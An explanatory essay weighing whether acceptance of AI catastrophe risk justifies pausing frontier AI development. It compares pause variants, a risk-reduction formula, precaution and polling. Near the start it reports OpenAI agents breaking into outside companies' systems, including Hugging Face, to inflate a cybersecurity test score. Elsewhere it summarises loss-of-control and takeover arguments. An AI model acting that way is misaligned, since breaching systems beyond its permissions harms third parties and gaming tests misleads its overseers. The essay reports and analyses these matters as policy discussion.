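# Does accepting that AI risk is real justify pausing AI development?

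## The dispute, its terms and the policies called a pause

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to training or improving the most capable AI models, with a stated scope and a condition for restarting. Researchers, company heads and politicians have argued about the idea since early 2023. Some reject it because they think the warnings about AI are overblown. Many others accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree about whether anyone should stop building it. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

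The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training stronger ones. These models can write, program, analyse documents and, increasingly, act as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, which also includes Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies.

Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the chips are expensive and specialised and that a frontier developer needs thousands of them. A government that wants to limit training therefore has something physical to find and count. But counting chips would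 not capture improvements in algorithms, which also let developers get stronger models from the same chips.

Advocates of a long halt worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended and people cannot correct them or switch them off. Developers create a model through an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can then set a goal by hand or say with certainty how the model will act in situations unlike its training. A small example came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows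 for safety slowdown* (2026).

Misuse is harm people deliberately do with AI, such as cyberattacks, new biological weapons or mass surveillance by a government that wants to entrench itself. Economic disruption is the damage from automation that happens faster than workers and institutions can adjust. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive such disasters. They consider loss of control more serious because humanity might not recover from it.

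### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the remedy

A remedy is a specific policy for reducing a risk. People can agree that a risk exists without agreeing on a remedy, as they have in the AI debate from the start.

The public argument over a pause began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, which is a legal or treaty ban on a kind of development, often with no fixed end date. During the pause, labs and independent experts would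 write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the total number of signatories later reached 31,810.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he had trouble seeing how a pause could work globally, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. He called AI an existential risk and, in the same week, called a pause "utterly unrealistic", as Daniel reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023). Hinton said that if the United States stopped, China would not. In remarks that MIT Sloan recorded, he allowed that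 stopping might be rational, but thought it naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing.

The letter also drew criticism for asking too little. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that if people held AI development to the engineering standards of an ordinary bridge, they would shut it down tomorrow. He did not sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short.

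On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word sentence that almost everyone in the dispute could sign. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Gates signed it, as did the heads of the three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

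The sentence contains no remedy, and the omission was deliberate. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, quotes the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who worried that in a longer text "people might object to small details" and hoped that the statement would prompt more thought about policy. Meyer's less charitable explanation was that company heads could sign because the text committed them to nothing. Both explanations may be true. Either way, a signature is not evidence of the signer's view of a pause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both this statement and the text calling for a pause. Altman and Gates signed only the statement, and Musk signed only the call for a pause.

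In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than in 2023. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 70,000 people have signed, including Hinton.

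The company heads moved towards pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July to support work on tools for pacing. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, promoted the counterargument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause and a law against the most advanced AI. President Trump pushed back against any slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei has since said that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China,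 according to Betz in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

Differing estimates of the danger do not fully explain the dispute. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei, who runs an AI company, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence by treaty.

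### One word for several policies

People who argue about "a pause" often have different policies in mind. They disagree even about what to call the October 2025 statement, which is only a few dozen words long. A signatory writing in Asia Times described it as a call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook who also signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

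The details of a proposed pause matter more than its label. They include who stops, which activity stops, what triggers the pause, how long it lasts, what ends it and who enforces it.

The 2023 letter answers only some of these questions clearly. It called on all labs to stop at once, for at least six months, training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but it gave no measure of power. Altman rightly complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Scher and colleagues would set the limit by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing by the level of capability that models reach within a given jurisdiction. Capability is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to know before the model exists.

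The letter was even vaguer about when the pause would end. The signatories wanted the new safety rules to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and wrote that powerful systems should not be developed until there was justified confidence in their effects. They did not say whether labs could resume after six months if the rules were unfinished. The letter could be read as asking for a half-year delay or a stop of unknown length, which have very different drawbacks. The signatories relied on the labs to enforce the pause, and on governments if the labs failed.

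The 2025 statement has roughly the opposite strengths. Its two conditions for lifting the prohibition are explicit, although someone would still have to decide when a consensus is broad enough. But the signatories named no enforcer and did not say which current work counts as developing superintelligence. The institute's definitions also differ slightly. The statement's preamble refers to AI that beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement refers to "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold a model could reach years earlier.

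Five versions of a pause recur in the debate. Their typical forms differ on nearly every feature, though the distinctions are less clear in actual proposals.

| Version | Who stops | Which activity | What starts it | How long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own delay | One developer | Some or all of its own training runs | The company's judgement, often after an incident | Days to months | The company's judgement that it is ready | The company |
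| Coordinated pacing | Several leading developers, perhaps in several countries | Nothing stops outright; models improve more slowly | An agreement or a government rule | As long as the parties think it necessary | Safety work that has caught up | Outside evaluators and governments |
| A conditional pause | The developers or countries that agreed to it | Training or release beyond a stated danger level | A warning sign named in advance | Until the problem is under control | Evidence that the danger behind the sign has passed | The parties, by checking one another, or a regulator |
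| A fixed-term national pause | Every developer in one country | Training above a stated size or capability | A law or government order | A set period, such as six months | The calendar, unless lawmakers renew it | The national government |
| A treaty ban without an end date | Every country that joins, with pressure on the rest | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A treaty that takes effect | Possibly decades | Agreement that developers can proceed safely | Governments, through inspection, chip tracking and sanctions |

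A pause is unilateral when one company or country acts alone, as OpenAI did when it decided to pause its own model training after the Hugging Face breach. A coordinated measure binds several companies or countries to a common commitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had this difference in mind when, in comments to Fortune (2026), he welcomed a temporary slowdown at Anthropic as a first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

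Strictly speaking, coordinated pacing is not a pause. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it does not mean halting training. It belongs in the comparison because both supporters and critics conflate the two, and because a strict enough limit on the speed of development would be hard to distinguish from a halt.

Writers use "conditional pause" in two senses. In the first, the parties agree on a pause in advance, and it begins only when a stated warning sign appears, such as a model passing a particular test of dangerous ability. In the second, the pause depends on other people joining. Fudan University describes one proposal as a conditional, collective action in which frontier labs in several countries suspend work together, subject to effective verification. Amodei's insistence on China is also a condition of this second kind. A pause could have one kind of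 condition without the other. Rivals might agree to stop together tomorrow with no warning sign, or a single company might promise to stop by itself if a test came out badly.

Verification, meaning how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, matters enormously for a treaty but hardly at all for a company's own delay. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause development, it said that the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few specifics and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine.

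### Why an argument about one version need not carry over

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on. This is a serious argument against a fixed-term national pause, and Scher and colleagues make it themselves, though they want a far more drastic policy. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and they conclude that a halt has to cover all countries. Amodei considers the same rivalry and concludes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. The objection has little force against a treaty that China has joined and is complying with. The open questions about such a treaty are whether China would sign it, whether anyone could detect cheating, and what governments might do with the powers needed to enforce it.

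Hinton dismissed a pause in May 2023 and signed the call for a prohibition in October 2025. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are compatible. His doubt in 2023 was about feasibility, meaning how likely governments and companies are to adopt a policy and carry it out as designed if people try for it. Someone can believe that competing labs will not stop for six months because of an open letter, and also that governments should forbid superintelligence until there is reason to think it safe.

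Another objection concerns compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Suppose a government bans large training runs for several years but leaves chip factories and data centres alone. When the ban lapses, developers have far more compute than before and may make years of progress in months, with less time to notice problems. The risk is greater the longer the pause lasts and the more suddenly it ends. It is slight for a company that delays one training run by a few weeks. Pacing largely avoids it if development continues and the limits loosen gradually. Under a treaty ban, the risk depends largely on whether governments still control the chips when they lift the ban.

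Arguments for one kind of pause are just as hard to apply to another. OpenAI's stop is good evidence that a frontier company can halt its own training when it wants to, but almost no evidence that two rival governments could convince each other that neither was running a secret project. Similarly, the irreversibility of extinction may justify a policy that requires great sacrifices if that policy would prevent extinction, but it does not show that a delay of a few weeks is worth much unless someone can say what those weeks would accomplish.

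The policies differ as much in their drawbacks as in their benefits. A company that delays alone loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors, and its customers can switch to them. A treaty ban could delay new medicines and other gains for everybody, possibly for decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities.

The dangers also call for different restrictions. A halt to training leaves existing models in use, so criminals can keep misusing them and employers can keep replacing workers with them. A training limit is relevant to someone whose main worry is that the next model could design a pathogen, but addressing fraud with today's models requires restrictions on release and use, which most versions of a pause don't include.

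Opinion polls can be misread in the same way. When the Future of Life Institute launched the superintelligence statement, it also released a survey of Americans, which Hardin summarises. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone who did not back the status quo, even people who wanted ordinary regulation or had no firm view. The 64 percent endorsed a safety condition on a technology that does not yet exist, which does not show whether they would also want American companies to stop training their next models for six months while Chinese companies continued.

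## Whether the existence of a risk is enough to support a remedy

The simplest argument for a pause has one premise, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and concludes that developers should stop building it. Few serious advocates rely on that alone. Scher and colleagues, for instance, wrote an entire treaty. But the simple argument is common in slogans, and opponents of a pause often make the reverse argument, that nobody has proved the danger, so there is no case for stopping. Both sides then argue about how big the risk is, as though the answer would settle what to do.

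Written out in full, the argument needs four more premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. A pause would lower that risk.
3. The reduction would be worth more than the delay costs.
4. Companies or governments could carry out the pause and keep to it.
5. Nothing else they might do instead would be better.

A pause is justified only if the risk is serious and several other premises hold, including that a pause is feasible, would make people safer, and is better than the alternatives. A person can accept that the risk is serious and reject any of the other premises without contradiction, and many people do. Hinton objected in 2023 that nobody could carry out a pause. Sacks, in his argument about adversaries, in effect denies that stopping would make Americans safer. Someone who thinks mandatory testing would give most of the same protection with less disruption disputes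 that a pause is better than the alternatives.

The risk is still what philosophers call a "pro tanto reason", a consideration that favours an action without settling whether to take it. A leaking roof is a reason to patch the roof, but also to replace it or sell the house. The leak alone does not determine which option is best, although it does count against doing nothing. In the same way, a serious risk from AI is a reason for a pause, but equally for safety research, inspections or stricter liability law.

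The best-known statement of the gap between a problem and a proposed remedy comes from a 1988 episode of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which two senior civil servants mock the way politicians reason: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. This argument, now called the politician's syllogism, fails because "something" changes meaning. The first line means that at least one action is necessary, and the second means only that the proposal is an action. A proposal defended this way may still be right. A pause would be justified, for example, if it were the only possible action and doing nothing were worse.

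American school and college debaters use a checklist called the stock issues. A team that proposes a policy has to show that there is a harm, that the present system causes it or will not fix it, and that the plan would reduce it, which debaters call solvency. The opposing team can attack any of these points. It can also argue that the plan's disadvantages outweigh its benefits, or propose a better policy, called a counterplan. The opposing team can therefore concede the harm completely and still win the debate.

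How much a pause would reduce AI risk depends on what causes the risk, because halting training does little about the misuse of models that companies have already released. Developers might also slow down without any new rule, in which case a law would add less than its supporters expect.

### Putting the premises into one calculation

Suppose a pause has a probability *q* of working. If it works, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points, and if it fails, it raises that chance by *b* points. A failed pause could raise the chance of catastrophe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, or if the pause collapsed after computing hardware had piled up for years.

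The last quantity, *d*, is the harm from the delay, including the late arrival of medicines and other benefits, measured in the same percentage points. One way to convert this harm into points is to ask how much extra chance of catastrophe a person would accept to avoid the delay. If they would accept at most half a point, *d* is 0.5.

On average, a pause then lowers the risk by

*q·a − (1 − q)·b*

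where the first term is the protection from a pause that works and the second is the damage from one that fails, each weighted by its probability. For a pause to be worthwhile, this reduction has to exceed *d*. What remains after subtracting *d* also has to exceed the net gain from the best alternative.

As an invented example, assume that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without a pause, that a successful pause would lower it by 4 percentage points, and that a failed pause would raise it by 2. If the pause has a 50 percent chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2, or 1 point, and the risk falls to 9 percent. If it has a 20 percent chance, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.8 points, and the risk rises to 10.8 percent. The pause lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above 2/(4 + 2), or one in three.

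Now suppose that the delay costs 0.5 points and that the best alternative, perhaps mandatory testing, would bring a net gain of 0.8 points.

| Chance that the pause works | Risk afterwards | Net gain after the cost of delay | Better than doing nothing? | Better than the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | −1.3 points | No | No |
| 33% | 10.0% | −0.5 points | No | No |
| 50% | 9.0% | +0.5 points | Yes | No |
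| 80% | 7.2% | +2.3 points | Yes | Yes |

With these figures, the pause needs at least a 42 percent chance of working to beat doing nothing, and at least 55 percent to beat testing. People who agree exactly about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they differ on how likely a pause is to work, and more evidence about the danger would not resolve their disagreement. The base risk of 10 percent is not in the formula, and matters mainly because it limits how much risk any policy can remove.

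A government weighing a pause in training against required testing could do both, so it should compare testing alone with testing plus a pause. Debaters make the same point when they ask whether a counterplan competes with the plan.

The formula is crude because it leaves out pauses that partly work and gives equal weight to a point of risk added and a point removed, which some supporters of a precautionary principle would not accept. The four numbers also differ for each version of a pause. A company that plans to delay its next training run by a month will almost certainly do it, so *q* is near 1, but *a* may be close to zero. A treaty ban could have a large *a* and a small *q*. Still, people who use the formula have to say which number they disagree about.

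### Whether a high enough risk closes the gap

A natural reply is that this weighing is irrelevant when the danger is great enough. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made the best-known case for near-certain disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth.

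Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers cannot set a model's goals by hand. Training selects for useful behaviour and leaves the model with whatever internal goals happened to produce it. Those goals may match human wishes well enough in training, then diverge once the system is far more capable and has new options. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goal would have a use for the energy and materials that people depend on, and would win a conflict over them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first real failure here would leave nobody to learn from it. Critics dispute most of these steps, especially the assumption of a single decisive test. They expect a long series of weaker systems on which researchers can practise.

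If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the calculation does change a great deal. With an invented base risk of 98 percent, a failed pause can add at most 2 points. If a successful pause would remove 30 points, a pause needs at most a 2/32, or about 6 percent, chance of success to break even. Delay would also sacrifice less, because most of AI's long-run benefits would exist only in the 2 percent of cases in which people survive. Even a pause that merely postponed the disaster would give everyone some extra years of life.

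A very high risk therefore fills much of the gap in the short argument, because *b* and *d* are then close to zero. But it does not make a pause effective. If researchers were no closer to controlling superintelligence after a six-month pause, and developers then carried on as before, *a* would be about zero and the risk would still be 98 percent. Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the 2023 letter follows from this reasoning.

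Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply the rest of the argument. They want an international treaty that would gather advanced chips in places where inspectors can watch them, with states prepared to destroy a rogue data centre as a last resort. As long as the ban held everywhere, nobody could build the AI they fear, so *a* would be large. They reject doing safety research alongside rapid development because they think it would fail on the one attempt that counts. They still need *q*, the chance that rival governments would sign and enforce the treaty, and an account of how the ban would end. They suggest, among other things, using the time to make human researchers smarter, which would itself be a long programme.

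Many people who accept that the risk is real put it far below 98 percent. If it is 10 to 25 percent, as Amodei estimates, a bad policy could make it much higher, and the benefits that a delay would postpone are likely to arrive. The other premises then matter as much as they did in the first example.

### Whether a pause needs a high risk

The opposite mistake, which some critics make, is to treat a pause as so extreme that only near-certain disaster could justify it. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Gloor (2024) considers a case where the chance of ruin is only 5 percent and there is a robust argument that a five-year pause would lower it to 4 percent. Gloor thinks the pause would clearly be good on those assumptions, even though some people would die preventable deaths in the meantime. The 5 percent figure is for the sake of argument, and Gloor's own estimate of the risk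 is 70 percent.

Gloor's example is a good answer to anyone who demands a risk above 50 percent before even discussing a pause. It shows that we should estimate the change in risk, and that this change can be valuable even when the risk is small. But the example assumes the hardest thing to establish, which is that the pause lowers the risk even after allowing for the chance that it fails. The assumption is built into the fall from 5 to 4 percent, which is the entire value of *q·a − (1 − q)·b*.

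It is still unclear how much harm a delay would do and whether there are better alternatives. One percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of about 80 million of the people now alive. But five years is a long time to wait if advanced AI would cure common diseases, so "clearly" may be too strong for someone who counts only present people. An alternative that cut the risk to 4 percent without the five-year wait would be better than the pause.

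Gloor accepts that a pause could have bad side effects. It might be politically hard to restart development after safety researchers had made their breakthroughs, or a hostile country might get closer to building the technology. Gloor argues that critics should judge the best pause advocates could realistically get, rather than one that makes no attempt to limit such effects. That seems fair, but the same standard applies to advocates, who cannot credit a likely compromise with the benefits of an ideal global halt. One reply to Gloor raised a worry about timing. If campaigners tried to stop each new model and nothing terrible happened, the idea of a pause might be discredited by the time it was needed.

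In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took seriously the difference between an ideal pause and a likely one. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems fairly soon and on the current path. He thought even decades might not be enough time to prepare. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI, new hardware for large training runs, and algorithms that make training more efficient.

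He nevertheless declined to endorse campaigning for a pause, because he feared it would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs without restricting hardware or algorithms, so progress would be unusually fast once the ban ended. Loopholes might make compliance depend on honesty, so the most worried developers would drop out and the least worried would lead. These possibilities all belong in *b*.

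Karnofsky judged two imperfect pauses differently, although his estimate of the danger was the same in both cases. He thought a US law against training runs beyond the existing state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put limits on the risk. He thought so even without international enforcement, partly because of the signal the law would send abroad. He expected a pause by executive order to be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it, officials enforced it unevenly and hardware kept improving. He held both judgements with low confidence, and said he did not want to stand in the way if more people came to favour a pause.

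He instead supported responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise not to exceed a given level of capability until they have suitable protections. In debating terms this was a counterplan, although he also expected that regulation would be necessary and stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A reader may reasonably discount his support for company policies for that reason, but the conflict of interest does not make the partial pauses he described any less likely.

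### Denying the risk because of the remedy

Whether a remedy is unpleasant has no bearing on whether the problem is real. Someone who dislikes a pause, perhaps because it would give officials power over private computing, may make the reverse mistake and conclude that the danger is exaggerated. But a person can consistently believe both that a pause would be ruinous and that AI may kill everyone.

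Psychologists have evidence that people make this mistake about other issues. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three about the environment and one about crime. In the best-known experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, along with a proposed policy response. Among Republicans, 22 percent agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

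Liberals reacted similarly to a policy that threatened their own views. They were much more worried about violence by intruders when they read that gun control would reduce it than when they read that gun control would increase it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). Campbell explained in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

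The 33-point gap comes from a small study. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so only a few dozen Republicans can have seen each version of the climate policy. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples, but a direct replication is hard to find. In the most relevant later study, published in 2024, the economists Lasse Stoetzer and Florian Zimmermann used a preregistered design to test motivated reasoning about climate change on about 4,000 US adults. They gave some participants a selfish reason to doubt the problem, the chance to keep money that would otherwise go to climate organisations, and found no evidence that it changed what people believed. This does not refute the earlier finding, because a small sum of money is not the same as a policy that offends someone's politics, but it does make the general mechanism look weaker than the 2014 figures suggest.

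An AI version of the experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could show everyone the same warning about loss of control, tell half of them that the remedy was a government ban on large training runs and the other half that it was compulsory insurance for developers, and then ask how likely they thought the danger was. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Until someone does, solution aversion among opponents of a pause is a plausible guess. Advocates may be biased too, since people who already want to restrain technology companies may find an alarming estimate easy to believe. Even a good experiment would not show which side is right about AI, because people can have a motive for believing something that is true.

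If the effect is real, campaigners who present a pause as the only response to AI risk could lead people who hate that idea to reject the risk as well. The Center for AI Safety avoided this in 2023 by leaving remedies out of its statement.

### What surveys measure

Most Americans are worried about AI, and most think it is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27 percent answered "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too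 fast*).

The result does not seem to depend much on which answers were offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question from February that included "not sure" as an option. In that poll, 63 percent still thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow, and 16 percent were not sure. Perhaps most of the people who were not sure would have chosen "about right" without that option, although the two polls were seven months apart and questioned different people.

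*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample US surveys of general attitudes to AI. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In Quinnipiac University's survey, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent expected the reverse. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

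Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk to human survival. That is a fair reading, but a person can be somewhat concerned whether they think the chance is 1 percent or 50 percent. Answers about pace also don't show what people are worried about. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Some of those who think AI is moving too fast may only be afraid for their jobs.

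When pollsters ask about a pause directly, about two-thirds of Americans tend to approve. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults. Its question mentioned that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven percent were in favour, 16 percent opposed and 17 percent unsure. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it. That bill combines a temporary halt to advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the figure does not show how many people want both.

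These questions leave out most of the premises needed to get from a risk to a pause. The Verasight question includes no cost, rival country or alternative policy, and its wording contains an endorsement from experts. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64 percent backed an immediate pause and 73 percent backed slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37 percent of them backed both. Those people may have wanted one first and then the other, or they may have been agreeing with anything that sounded careful.

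AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most informative poll because it made people choose between policies. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Yet 82 percent of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Support for a ban on local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI-specific rules to data centres with AI safeguards.

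The institute recruited these voters from online panels that anyone can join, and Roser excluded such polls from his comparison because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3 percent with a random sample. So the exact percentages may be off. The drop from 63 to 21 percent is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the same respondents and is far too large to be noise. It suggests that much of the public support for a ban is opposition to having no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

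Some pollsters have asked voters to weigh AI safety against falling behind other countries. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, found more support for safety rules than for protecting the American lead. Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Both results suggest that the public cares less about the race than politicians do. But they concern caution and regulation in general, and a voter who would accept losing some of America's lead for safety rules might not accept the larger loss that a unilateral halt could bring.

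The age groups most concerned about AI are not reliably the ones most in favour of caution. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In the Fox News poll, however, voters under 30 were more inclined to favour a slower pace, and those over 65 to forge ahead. The samples and questions differ, so this may mean little, but it is a reason not to treat a measure of worry as a measure of support for a policy.

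Public surveys can't be used to estimate *a*, *b* or *d*, because respondents can't know how much safety research a pause would allow or what would be lost by delaying. Public opinion is relevant to *q*, since elected governments can more easily pass and keep popular laws, but the evidence is mixed. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Fox News found voters almost evenly divided over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee the technology. All of these polls are also American, and a coordinated pause would depend on other countries.

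AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, and they were less inclined to slow it down when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Their answers may have changed since then because AI has changed so much, and people who choose to work in a field are likely to want it to advance. About 70 percent thought safety research should have a higher priority, which is one of the alternatives a pause would have to improve on.

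## Precaution, proportionality and the burden of proof

The premises that connect a risk to a pause are hard to establish, so people often look for a general rule that would settle the question without them. The best known is the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". It comes from environmental policy, where regulators had often acted too late because they waited for proof that a substance such as asbestos was harmful. Applied to AI, the principle seems to support a pause even if nobody can show that a catastrophe is likely.

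The precautionary principle has many versions. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that they all combine a damage condition (what kind of harm must be threatened), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for that harm must be) and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell (2004) start from this structure in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*.

Someone who calls for "precaution" on AI has not proposed a policy until they specify the damage to be prevented, the evidence required and the remedy. The damage is usually extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though someone could also invoke the precautionary principle against mass unemployment. The evidence required could range from a story that nobody can rule out to repeated experiments in which models evade their developers. The remedy could be anything from a reporting rule to a treaty ban.

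Turner and Hartzell add that people use "precautionary measure" for four different things: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, and repairing it afterwards. A pause in training is a way of abstaining. Safety testing makes harm less likely, and a system for shutting models down quickly would limit it. A compensation fund would repair some kinds of damage, but not extinction. Turner and Hartzell also point out that the principle is meant for cases where nobody fully understands the causes of a danger, yet choosing an effective precaution requires some understanding of them. If researchers don't know whether the dangerous step will come from more compute or from a better algorithm, they can't be sure that a limit on compute would prevent it.

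### Weak and strong versions

The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

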